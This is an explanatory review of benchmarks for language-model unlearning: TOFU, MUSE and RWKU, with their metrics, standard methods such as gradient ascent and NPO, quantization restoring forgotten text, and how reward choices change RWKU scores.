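# Benchmarks for language model unlearning after TOFU: MUSE, RWKU and SemEval-2025 Task 4

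## Background: what it means to test whether a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen data or knowledge without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, much of the demand comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require a company, with exceptions, to delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover models the company trained on the data as well, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading remains open to dispute. Demand also comes from copyright disputes, such as the lawsuits several newspapers have filed against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their work, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) recount in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

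A company cannot delete a person's address from a model the way it would delete a row from a database, because nobody can identify which weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hold it. The dependable remedy is to remove the data from the training set and train a new model. This is often prohibitively expensive for a large model, and the company may have to repeat it when more deletion requests arrive. Unlearning methods aim for the same result by briefly training the existing model further.

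In unlearning research, the forget set is the data, or the questions about it, whose content the model should lose. The retain set is the data on which the model should perform as before. The target model is the model before unlearning, which still holds the forget-set content. The retrained model is a comparison model trained in the same way but without the forget set.

A model retrained without the forget set may still answer some forget-set questions correctly, because the same fact appears elsewhere in its training data or because similar cases make the answer easy to guess. If this retrained model is the standard, unlearning should remove only what the forget set added.

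### TOFU

Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The strict version of the standard therefore requires that, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them is within a small margin of the probability that retraining does. Checking this takes many models. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU* that a 2023 unlearning competition required more than 500 copies, which is impractical for language models.

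TOFU avoids the problem by using invented data. The researchers had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all of them. (Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a finished model.) Since the authors are fictitious, a model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning. Producing a retrained model also takes little compute, because it requires only another fine-tuning run without the forget set, which holds 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

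TOFU's main score, forget quality, is based on a "truth ratio" for each forget-set question. This is the average probability that the model gives to five false answers, divided by the probability of a paraphrased true answer, with each probability adjusted for length. If the false answers average 0.1 and the true one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still clearly favours the true answer. The paraphrase helps detect a model that has lost the exact wording but kept the fact. Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios have the same distribution. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A high p-value is good because it means the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

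None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached the customary forget-quality threshold of 0.05 when forgetting two authors. With larger forget sets, some methods scored well, but only by making the model unusable. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that a model that produces gibberish may score well, because it can give true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities and so end up with the same truth ratios as the retrained model. They therefore report forget quality alongside model utility. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retain set, real authors and general facts, so one score near zero makes the whole figure low.

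TOFU is deliberately narrow. Its forget sets consist of short question-answer pairs and contain no long text that a model might recite. The model learns all the facts to be forgotten during fine-tuning, whereas the facts a real claimant would want removed were usually learned in pretraining, the main round of training on web text. TOFU also tests only a single deletion request, while a company would receive many over time.

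Later benchmarks addressed these gaps. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of news articles and the Harry Potter books, including in successive requests. *RWKU* (2024) targets information about 200 famous people that released models already contain. This is close to the opposite of TOFU's choice, since Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person with one Wikipedia mention and doubted that forgetting a former president has a clear meaning. SemEval-2025 Task 4 set up a competition between methods, and *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides a common framework that also checks the metrics.

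### Two measuring tools

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text a model's output reproduces. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. TOFU uses the recall version, which divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference.

One answer in TOFU is the ten-word sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If the model gives the same sentence after unlearning but replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance", eight of the ten words match, so ROUGE-L recall is 0.8 even though the fact is gone. If it answers only "Historical Fiction", it still gives the fact, but recall is 0.2 because only two words match.

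Although the example is contrived, the weakness is real. Dorna and colleagues make the same criticism, that a model can score high by matching parts of the answer unrelated to the target fact. A model can also score above zero without having seen the data. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before any fine-tuning on them, and 0.98 afterwards. A method that drives ROUGE-L to zero therefore pushes the model well below the score of one that never saw the data.

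The other tool is the membership inference attack (MIA), a method for inferring whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest kind uses the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Models usually have lower loss on text they trained on, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

AUC measures how well the guess works. It is the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set text looks more like training data (has lower loss) than a randomly chosen text the model never saw. Suppose two forget-set texts have losses of 1.2 and 2.1, and two unseen texts have losses of 2.0 and 2.6. The forget-set text has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If unlearning moves the forget-set losses to 1.9 and 2.7, the forget-set text has the lower loss in only two pairs, and the AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better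 than random guessing.

Now suppose that unlearning goes too far and the losses rise to 8 and 9, so the AUC falls to 0. An attacker who reverses the guess is then right every time, because no ordinary unseen text has such a high loss. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning, and they call it under-unlearning when the loss stays too low. The right comparison is the retrained model's AUC rather than exactly 0.5, since the forget-set texts and the unseen texts may differ in ways unrelated to training.

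### How the standard methods work, and how one of them breaks

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss. Gradient ascent (GA) runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set and raises it. With L(F) for the average loss on the forget set and L(R) for the average loss on the retain set, the basic methods minimise these quantities:

- Gradient ascent: −L(F)
- Gradient difference: −L(F) + L(R)
- Gradient ascent with a KL penalty: −L(F) + the average KL divergence between the target model's predictions and the current model's, on the retain set

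KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. On the retain set, gradient difference trains the model to predict the correct text, while the KL penalty keeps its predictions close to the target model's.

−L(F) has no lower bound. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so halving the probability of a forget-set answer lowers −L(F) by the same amount whether the model started at one in two or one in a billion. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of text the model has already forgotten. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simple classifier that the weights keep changing at a steady rate as forgetting proceeds. The same weights produce everything else the model writes, so it eventually writes gibberish. When the team used gradient ascent to forget 1% of TOFU, forget quality peaked at the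 sixth training step and then fell sharply. Stopping early would help, but the right time to stop varied from case to case, with no pattern the team could find.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats the forget-set text as the rejected one. Write p for the probability that the current model gives to that text and p₀ for the probability under the target model. The loss to minimise is:

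NPO loss = (2/β) × the average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

As p approaches zero, this loss approaches its lower bound of zero. Each update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), which starts at 1 and falls as the model assigns the text less probability. The setting β controls how fast the weight falls. When an answer's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its starting value, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 0.1, the value used in MUSE. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

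So NPO slows the damage but does not prevent it. In a logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. When forgetting 10% of the TOFU data, only NPO combined with training on the retain set kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility.

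More surprisingly, increasing the weight of the retain-set term also improved forgetting at first. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the term preserves sentence templates while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers like those of the retrained model. These answers count as successful forgetting only because TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. A test that rewards low ROUGE-L would penalise the intact template, as in the "Romance" example.

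### Two goals under one name

Unlearning can aim to remove the influence of certain data from a model or to stop the model from producing certain content. Bogen and colleagues call these removal and suppression, and argue that neither guarantees the other. A company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data, retrain, and still have a model that draws something very like him because it generalised from the rest of the data. A model can also refuse to recite a phone number that its weights still encode.

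Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the first goal. Their definition requires a precisely specified forget set and an unlearned model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that set. They insist only on the retrained model as the baseline and leave open how to measure the distance from it. They consider refusing harmful requests, removing "knowledge about Stephen King" and overwriting a fact to be different problems, because someone has to decide by policy what the target includes. For example, forgetting Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels or the film adaptations.

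The main worry is that testing a model's outputs may not show whether it has forgotten. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to unlearn them. The model could pass an output test by refusing every question from that dataset, yet keep the general mathematical skill it gained from the traces. If a model retrained without the traces would lack that skill, the unlearned model should lack it too.

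TOFU broadly meets this criterion because its forget quality metric compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, though Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers use TOFU's data but omit that comparison. They consider MUSE mixed because its privacy test compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's, but a lower ROUGE-L counts as better on its tests of recited text and factual knowledge. RWKU has no retrained model, so in their view it measures how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

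There is still a good practical case for suppression, and Yoon and colleagues accept much of it. The harm often comes from exposure. If a chatbot recites someone's address, that person mainly needs it to stop. A retrained model might still recite the address if it also appears in data nobody asked to delete, or it might invent a false address where a refusal would be better. Suppression also needs no access to the training data, and retraining the largest models for comparison may be infeasible. Yoon and colleagues reply that the difficulty of meeting a standard doesn't justify giving its name to an easier one, and that researchers without a retrained model should state which proxy they used or claim only non-disclosure. They add that suppression often fails, since rephrased questions or a little further fine-tuning can bring the content back.

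The reply seems right about what a paper may claim, but what a company should do depends on the request. Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably not be enough if a law required removing particular training data, though it may be enough in other cases.

Researchers have not agreed on the terms either. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction but almost reverses the labels. It uses "untraining" for equivalence to retraining without the forget set, and reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. A membership attack on the forget set is a suitable test of untraining, but a model can pass it and still retain the concept because it learned it from examples outside the forget set.

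## MUSE: six criteria checked against a retrained model

TOFU compares an unlearned model with a retrained one on short invented answers. MUSE, which Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and colleagues posted in July 2024, makes the same kind of comparison on long real texts. It also tests whether the model recites the texts, whether a membership inference attack can detect that they were in its training data, and how the model performs when deletion requests get larger or come one after another.

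### Texts and models

MUSE has two corpora. News contains BBC articles from after August 2023, split at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that no model trains on. Its base model is LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta released before the articles appeared. Books uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki as the retain set, so the model should forget the novels but keep general facts about their world. Its base model is ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the novels.

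The News forget set has 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For Books, Shi and colleagues give 1.1 million in three tables and 3.3 million in another, even in the revised version. The seven novels total about a million words, so 1.1 million must be correct. The 3.3 million figure matches the enlarged news corpus they use to test larger unlearning requests.

MUSE makes the target model by fine-tuning the base model for five epochs (passes through the data) on the forget and retain sets together. It makes the retrained model by fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set alone. As in TOFU, "retraining" therefore means repeating only the fine-tuning, which takes little compute. The comparison is fair only if the base model's training data did not already include the forget set. Methods that train on retain data during unlearning get a separate portion of it, so they never train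 on the texts that the utility questions come from.

Unlearning runs for at most ten epochs and stops at the first epoch where the model's utility falls below the retrained model's. This rule is too coarse for gradient ascent (GA) and plain negative preference optimization (NPO), which destroy the model's utility by the end of the first epoch.

The stopping rule is also hard to reconcile with the reported runs on Books. The target model's utility is 66.9, already below the retrained model's 74.5, so the rule should stop a run after one epoch unless utility first rises by several points. Yet Shi and colleagues list five epochs for GA with a KL penalty and four for NPO with the same penalty. The penalty holds the model close to the target, so it seems unlikely to have raised utility that much.

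### The six criteria

Verbatim memorisation measures recitation. The evaluator gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the real one:

VerbMem = the average over forget-set passages of ROUGE-L(model's continuation, true continuation)

MUSE uses the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which balances recall against precision, so a model cannot raise its score by padding the output.

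Knowledge memorisation uses questions about the same texts:

KnowMem = the average over question-answer pairs of ROUGE-L(model's answer, reference answer)

GPT-4 wrote the question-answer pairs from excerpts of 2,048 tokens. Shi and colleagues told it to ask something that only the excerpt could answer and to copy a short answer from it word for word. They discarded pairs whose answer did not appear in the excerpt, but this check does not catch bad questions. One of their examples, from the fan wiki, asks which spell opens things and gives the answer "Portuguese", so a model that named the right spell would score zero.

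MUSE measures utility by computing the same KnowMem score on the retain set. This tests whether the model still knows the other news articles or the fan wiki, but not its reasoning, general knowledge or fluency.

Privacy leakage relies on a membership inference attack called Min-K% Prob. The attack takes the tokens in a text to which the model gave the lowest probability (the bottom 40% by default) and averages their log probabilities. Text from the training data usually contains fewer tokens that the model finds very improbable, so its average is higher. MUSE then compares the attack's AUC on the unlearned and retrained models:

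PrivLeak = 100 × (unlearned AUC − retrained AUC) / retrained AUC

The AUC's direction is easy to get wrong because the code that Shi and colleagues released treats the forget set as the unseen class, which reverses the AUC from the worked example in the background section. An AUC near 0 means that forget-set texts look like training data, and an AUC near 1 means that they look even less like training data than text the model was never trained on.

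On News, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. The target model's PrivLeak is −99.8, so its AUC is 0.47 × 0.002, or about 0.001, and the attack identifies the forget set almost perfectly. Gradient difference scores 108.1, close to the maximum of about 113, so its AUC is 0.47 × 2.081, or about 0.98. The attack again separates the two sets almost perfectly, this time because unlearning went too far.

A method passes if PrivLeak lies between −5 and 5, which on News means an AUC between roughly 0.45 and 0.49. A method with an AUC of exactly 0.5, where the attacker can only guess, would score about 6 and narrowly fail, because the retrained model is the standard. A threshold this tight makes little sense for a privacy claim.

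The last two criteria, scalability and sustainability, concern how well a method handles the large and repeated removal requests a company may receive. For scalability, Shi and colleagues enlarged the News forget set in steps from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. For sustainability, they divided the 3.3 million tokens into four parts and unlearned them one after another, treating each as a separate request. With GA, NPO and their variants, utility fell as the forget set grew and tended to fall with each further request. They tracked only utility in these tests, so the results do not show whether text removed in the first request stayed forgotten after the fourth.

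### What the eight methods scored

Six of the eight methods are GA and NPO, each run alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL penalty. The other two start by training the target model further on the forget set until it overfits, which gives a "reinforced" model. Task Vector subtracts the resulting change in weights from the target model. Who's Harry Potter (WHP), named after a 2023 paper, leaves the target's weights alone and adjusts its predictions as it writes:

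p(next token) = p_target − α × (p_reinforced − p_target)

WHP lowers the output probability of tokens that became more likely with extra training on the forget set. This is clearly suppression, since WHP still runs the unaltered target model.

| News | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
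| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| GA + KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task Vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| WHP | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

| Books | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leakage | Utility |
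|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| GA + KL penalty | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Task Vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
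| WHP | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

No method comes close to the retrained model on all four measures. GA has the best forgetting scores on News, with 0 on both memorisation tests and a leakage score of 5.2, just outside the passing range, but its utility is also 0. The leakage score is probably good only because the model is broken and predicts forgotten and unseen articles about equally badly.

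That score is also unstable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Zhang group behind NPO, reran GA on News in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. GA again scored 0 on memorisation and utility, but leakage was 40.4.

On News, a model unlearned using NPO with retain-set training no longer recites the articles but can still answer many questions about them. Its verbatim recall falls to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8, but its knowledge score is still 54.6, against 33.1 for the retrained model. The 95% confidence interval for that knowledge score, 47.5 to 61.5, overlaps the target model's. A copyright owner might accept this result, but a person whose private details were in the articles would not.

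On Books, the same method scores 0 on both tests and loses most of its utility. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the News retain set consists of articles much like those in the forget set, whereas the fan wiki reads nothing like a novel. The method was also trained for ten epochs on News but only one on Books. When Zhang and colleagues reran it on Books, its knowledge score was 13.4 and its utility 58.6, instead of 0 and 22.8. A MUSE score therefore depends on the training settings as well as the method, so it is risky to quote it as a property of the method alone.

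Shi and colleagues' text does not always match their table. They write that every method reduces utility by between 24.2% and 100%, but Task Vector increases it by 1.5% on News and several other losses are below 20%. They describe Task Vector as especially effective at removing memorisation, though it barely changes verbatim recall on either corpus. They also label WHP's score of 109.6 on News as under-unlearning, although a large positive score indicates over-unlearning.

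Task Vector's near-zero effect is also odd because the appendix gives a scaling factor of 512, and subtracting 512 times the weight change should alter a model drastically. The set-up may be at fault, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

### Harry Potter outside the novels

The novels are a convenient test because they are long and the target model recites them almost perfectly. But they are also among the most discussed books in the world. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) object in *LUME* that similar content may appear in Wikipedia and on social media, so a model could still answer questions about the novels after unlearning them properly. They therefore use synthetic stories in their own benchmark.

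Comparison with the retrained model addresses part of this objection. That model has the same pretraining and trained on the same fan wiki, but never on the novels, and it scores 28.9 on the knowledge questions. This score already reflects whatever the model learned elsewhere, so an unlearned model that scores about 29 meets the standard.

The outside knowledge may not be large. The retrained model scores 33.1 on News, although the base model could not have seen those articles, so a score of around 30 may mostly reflect good guesses and partial word matches.

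The objection applies more strongly to how MUSE scores the test. A method that drives the score to 0 passes, even though it has also removed answers the model could properly have learned from the wiki or guessed. *DUSK*, by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, addresses this problem with a benchmark whose documents mix facts found only in the forget set with facts also found in the retain set. A method has to remove the facts found only in the forget set and keep the shared ones. MUSE's fan wiki questions test this only indirectly, because Shi and colleagues did not sort the facts by where they appear.

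### Compressing the model brings the text back

MUSE tests the model as unlearning leaves it. Companies often compress a model before using it by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Zhang and colleagues applied GA and NPO, with and without the retain-set terms, and measured the MUSE scores again after quantization.

At full precision, models unlearned with methods that try to protect utility kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but after rounding to 4 bits they kept 83%. For NPO with retain-set training, rounding raised verbatim recall of the novels from 0.4 to 66.0. On News, it moved the leakage score from 107.2, which indicates severe over-unlearning, to −99.8, exactly the target model's score before any unlearning.

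The retrained model is the important control. At 4 bits, its verbatim score on News fell slightly, from 20.8 to 18.5, and its leakage score moved only to −2.2. Compression does not make a model reproduce text it never saw, so the recovered text must still have been in the unlearned weights.

The explanation is simple rounding. With N bits, the compressed weight is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

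Suppose the largest weight is 200. At 4 bits the step Δ is 25, so a weight that unlearning moved from 3 to 8 rounds to 0 both before and after. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and the two values stay distinct. This fits the results, since 8-bit compression changed the scores very little. Unlearning methods use low learning rates and retain-set terms to keep weight changes small, because larger changes damage the model, and most of these small changes disappear at 4 bits.

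GA alone still scored 0 after compression because it had damaged the model too badly. On News, plain NPO had also scored 0 on everything but leakage, yet at 4 bits its knowledge score rose to 25.4 and its utility to 27.9. Two more sophisticated compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave similar results to simple rounding.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using a higher learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. With gradient difference on Books, this kept verbatim recall at 0 and knowledge at 4.8 after compression. MUSE's utility score at full precision rose from 44.2 to 49.3. But the model's score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, fell from 6.7 to 0, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 35.1 to 0.2. MUSE's utility test did not detect this damage because its questions cover only the fan wiki.

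### Scores in 2026

Newer methods have improved on the 2024 results on Books. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) introduces MASC. For each token in a forget-set text, MASC compares the model's score for the true token with its scores for the most likely alternatives, and lowers the true token's score only while it is still clearly higher than theirs. Training stops once few enough true tokens in a small sample of the forget set have clearly higher scores, so choosing a checkpoint doesn't require running the benchmark.

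On Books, MASC scores 0.9 on verbatim recall, 30.9 on knowledge and 65.3 on utility. The retrained model, which was never trained on the novels, scores 14.5, 30.3 and 68.7 in the same experiments. MASC is very close to it on knowledge and utility but reproduces much less text verbatim. MASC took 65 seconds on one GPU. NPO with a KL penalty took about 43 minutes and scored 0, 23.3 and 67.7. NPO's utility with the same penalty was only 44.6 in Shi and colleagues' original table, so much of the improvement on Books comes from better-tuned runs of an old method.

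News remains much harder. MASC lowers knowledge to 19.4, well below the retrained model's 32.6, but utility drops to 23.1, compared with 55.3 for the retrained model. NPO with a KL penalty keeps the most utility of any method compared, at 44.4, but its knowledge score is still 51.8. Di Gennaro and colleagues leave privacy leakage out of their main comparison, so these gains cover only three of the six criteria.

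*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) automates the search for unlearning loss functions. A small language model writes candidate losses, the system trains a model with each one and scores the result, and the language model revises the best candidates. The resulting losses beat earlier loss-based methods on MUSE. The best losses differed substantially between benchmarks, which Batorski and Swoboda attribute to differences in how the forget and retain data overlap.

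Their search will tend to favour over-unlearning wherever utility does not suffer. Half of each candidate's score comes from utility and half from forgetting, and more forgetting always raises the score, with no reward for matching the retrained model. On TOFU, the winning loss reduced ROUGE-L on the forget set to about 0, whereas the retrained model scores 0.39.

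## RWKU: removing what released models know about famous people

TOFU and MUSE first train a model on some material and then test whether a method can remove what it learned. RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), which Zhuoran Jin, Pengfei Cao and colleagues posted in June 2024, instead tests whether a method can remove what released models already learned about 200 famous people during pretraining.

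### A name and a model

An unlearning method in RWKU receives only the original model and a target such as "Stephen King", usually with a short description to avoid confusion. It gets no forget or retain corpus. Jin and colleagues argue that this is more realistic because handing over private or copyrighted text could leak it again, most developers of open models do not publish their training data, and a single fact may come from many documents that nobody could track down.

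Most unlearning methods still need text to train on, so RWKU prompts the original model to describe the person and uses these descriptions as the forget set.

This set-up rules out a retrained model. To make one for Stephen King, researchers would have to find every passage about him in the unpublished training data of Meta's LLaMA3 and pretrain the model without them, then do the same for each of the other people. RWKU therefore has no figure for how well a model trained without those passages would answer questions about King, and it counts a lower forget score as better, down to zero.

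### Building the probes

RWKU's 200 people are those with the most Wikipedia page views in a ranking of famous people. The team then checked that Phi-2, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 had learned about them. All three models reproduced Wikipedia text about these people more exactly than text from little-read pages or from pages newer than the models.

GPT-4 wrote an oversupply of questions from each person's Wikipedia page. The team put them to LLaMA3 8B, kept those it answered correctly, and checked the survivors by hand. This left 13,131 forget probes:

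- 3,268 fill-in-the-blank probes, which are Wikipedia sentences with a fact missing
- 2,879 ordinary questions, which rephrase the facts
- 6,984 adversarial questions, which use role-play, hints, other languages and similar devices to coax out an answer

The score for all three is ROUGE-L recall against the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

The filter makes sense because unlearning can only remove facts a model has learned, but it makes the benchmark specific to one model. LLaMA3 8B starts with a forget score of 79.6, while Microsoft's smaller Phi-3 Mini starts at 51.8. A score of 40 after unlearning is therefore a drop of 39.6 points for LLaMA3 but only 11.8 for Phi-3.

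Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts closely related to the person that the model should keep. The team found the related subjects through links on each person's Wikipedia page. After forgetting Stephen King, the model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Further tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, trivia and fluency.

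RWKU also has a membership test, but it works differently from the one in MUSE. The main version of RWKU's test compares the model's loss on text about the target with its loss on unrelated text. The loss on the target text should be clearly higher after unlearning, and a very high loss doesn't count against the method.

### Results on LLaMA3 and Phi-3

Jin and colleagues tested six methods of making a model forget one person at a time, and averaged the results over 100 people. The table gives the results for LLaMA3 8B. The methods in the table that involve training updated all the model's weights, using text or questions the model had generated.

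| LLaMA3 8B | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial | All forget probes | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| In-context unlearning | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Rejection tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 33.1 | 67.4 |
| Representation engineering | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| GA | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 41.9 | 79.0 |
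| Direct preference optimization | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 55.2 |

In-context unlearning has by far the lowest forget score, but it only adds an instruction telling the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. The model itself doesn't change, so anyone who has the weights can leave the instruction out. The instruction also suppresses related knowledge that the model should keep, and the neighbour score drops by 35 points.

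The instruction works much less well on Phi-3, where the forget score falls only from 51.8 to 36.0. The team describes this as almost no effect and attributes it to how well a model follows instructions. The score on fill-in-the-blank questions barely changes, from 47.1 to 45.2, but the score on ordinary questions falls by about 13 points.

Among the trained methods, NPO removes more of the target knowledge than GA but also does more damage to neighbouring knowledge. Both lose about one point on neighbouring knowledge for every three points of forgetting, so it is hard to say which is better. In-context unlearning achieves less than two points of forgetting for each neighbour point lost. On Phi-3, GA and NPO have nearly equal forget scores of 21.6 and 23.8.

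Two other methods damage unrelated knowledge. Representation engineering finds a direction in the model's internal activations that represents not knowing the person, then shifts the activations in that direction while the model generates text. This lowers the model's trivia score from 53.5 to 17.9. Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer made-up descriptions of the person over real ones, which lowers the score to 25.8. Jin and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for making things up about one person encourages it to do the same on other subjects.

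Rejection tuning is the clearest case of a method passing one kind of test and failing another. The model writes questions about the person, the researchers replace every answer with "I do not know the answer", and they fine-tune the model on the result. Its score on questions falls from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank prompts stays at 72.7. The model clearly still has the knowledge and has mostly learned to refuse when asked a question. Rejection tuning would rank second of the six methods if RWKU used only ordinary questions, and last if it used only blanks.

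Rejection tuning also lowers neighbour scores much more on questions, from 85.3 to 45.6, than on fill-in-the-blank probes, from 95.6 to 86.9, so the model refuses many questions about other subjects too. Most of this gap between formats is hard to see in the combined forget score, because adversarial questions make up just over half of the forget probes. Rejection tuning scores 33.1 overall and looks better than GA at 41.9, although GA lowers the fill-in-the-blank score far more. On Phi-3, rejection tuning has no effect, with a forget score of 51.7.

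The team also compared training on the model's own descriptions of the person with training on Wikipedia text. With GA on LLaMA3, the forget scores are almost the same (41.9 and 41.4), but the model's own text preserves neighbouring knowledge better (79.0 against 68.1). On Phi-3, the model's own text leads to much more forgetting (21.6 against 42.2). The team attributes these differences to the large amount of irrelevant material in Wikipedia pages, while the model's own text is closer to what it has memorised.

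The membership test gives the opposite result. GA on Wikipedia text raises the loss on text about the person from 227 to 1,641, while GA on self-written text raises it only to 259. The team treats this as a weakness of the self-written text. But the Wikipedia-trained model still answers the forget probes about equally well, and its loss on unrelated text has more than tripled. In RWKU, the high loss on text about the person counts as a success, although in MUSE it would probably count as over-unlearning.

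Forgetting many people at once is harder than forgetting one. In tests with 10 to 50 people, GA began to severely damage the model at 30. NPO and direct preference optimization could not remove the targeted knowledge while preserving the rest of what the model knew. Rejection tuning was the most stable, but this is less impressive because it leaves much of the targeted knowledge in place.

### The same score for different behaviour

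ROUGE-L does not distinguish a refusal from a false answer or a change of subject. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tested how much this matters by training models towards different behaviours and comparing their RWKU scores.

They used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each question about a person, the model writes eight answers and a reward function scores them. Each answer's advantage is

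A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The team kept the training procedure fixed and compared four rewards:

- **Word filter.** F = 1 if the answer contains none of a list of forbidden terms, and 0 otherwise.
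- **Filter with anti-refusal.** 0.4F + 0.6FN, where N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is not a refusal.
- **Rubric.** A language model gives 1 to a useful answer about the broader topic that reveals nothing about the person. Leaks and refusals get 0, and other faults get something in between.
- **Refusal.** The classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal.

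They then ran RWKU on each trained model and also had a different language model label its answers to 60 held-out questions per person. The figures below are medians over ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model. The RWKU columns show the change in points, and the other columns show the share of answers given each label.

| Reward | RWKU forget | RWKU neighbours | Useful on the broad topic | Reveals facts about the person | Refuses or avoids |
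|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | −31.6 | −7.3 | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Filter with anti-refusal | −21.7 | −5.7 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Rubric | −21.8 | −10.0 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | −26.1 | −12.9 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

All four rewards lower the forget score. The anti-refusal and rubric models have nearly the same drop, but the anti-refusal model reveals facts about the person in 45% of its answers and the rubric model in under 2%. The word filter has the largest drop on RWKU but still reveals facts in about a third of its answers. The rubric model scores high on both usefulness and avoidance because an answer can have several labels and "refuses or avoids" includes changing the subject.

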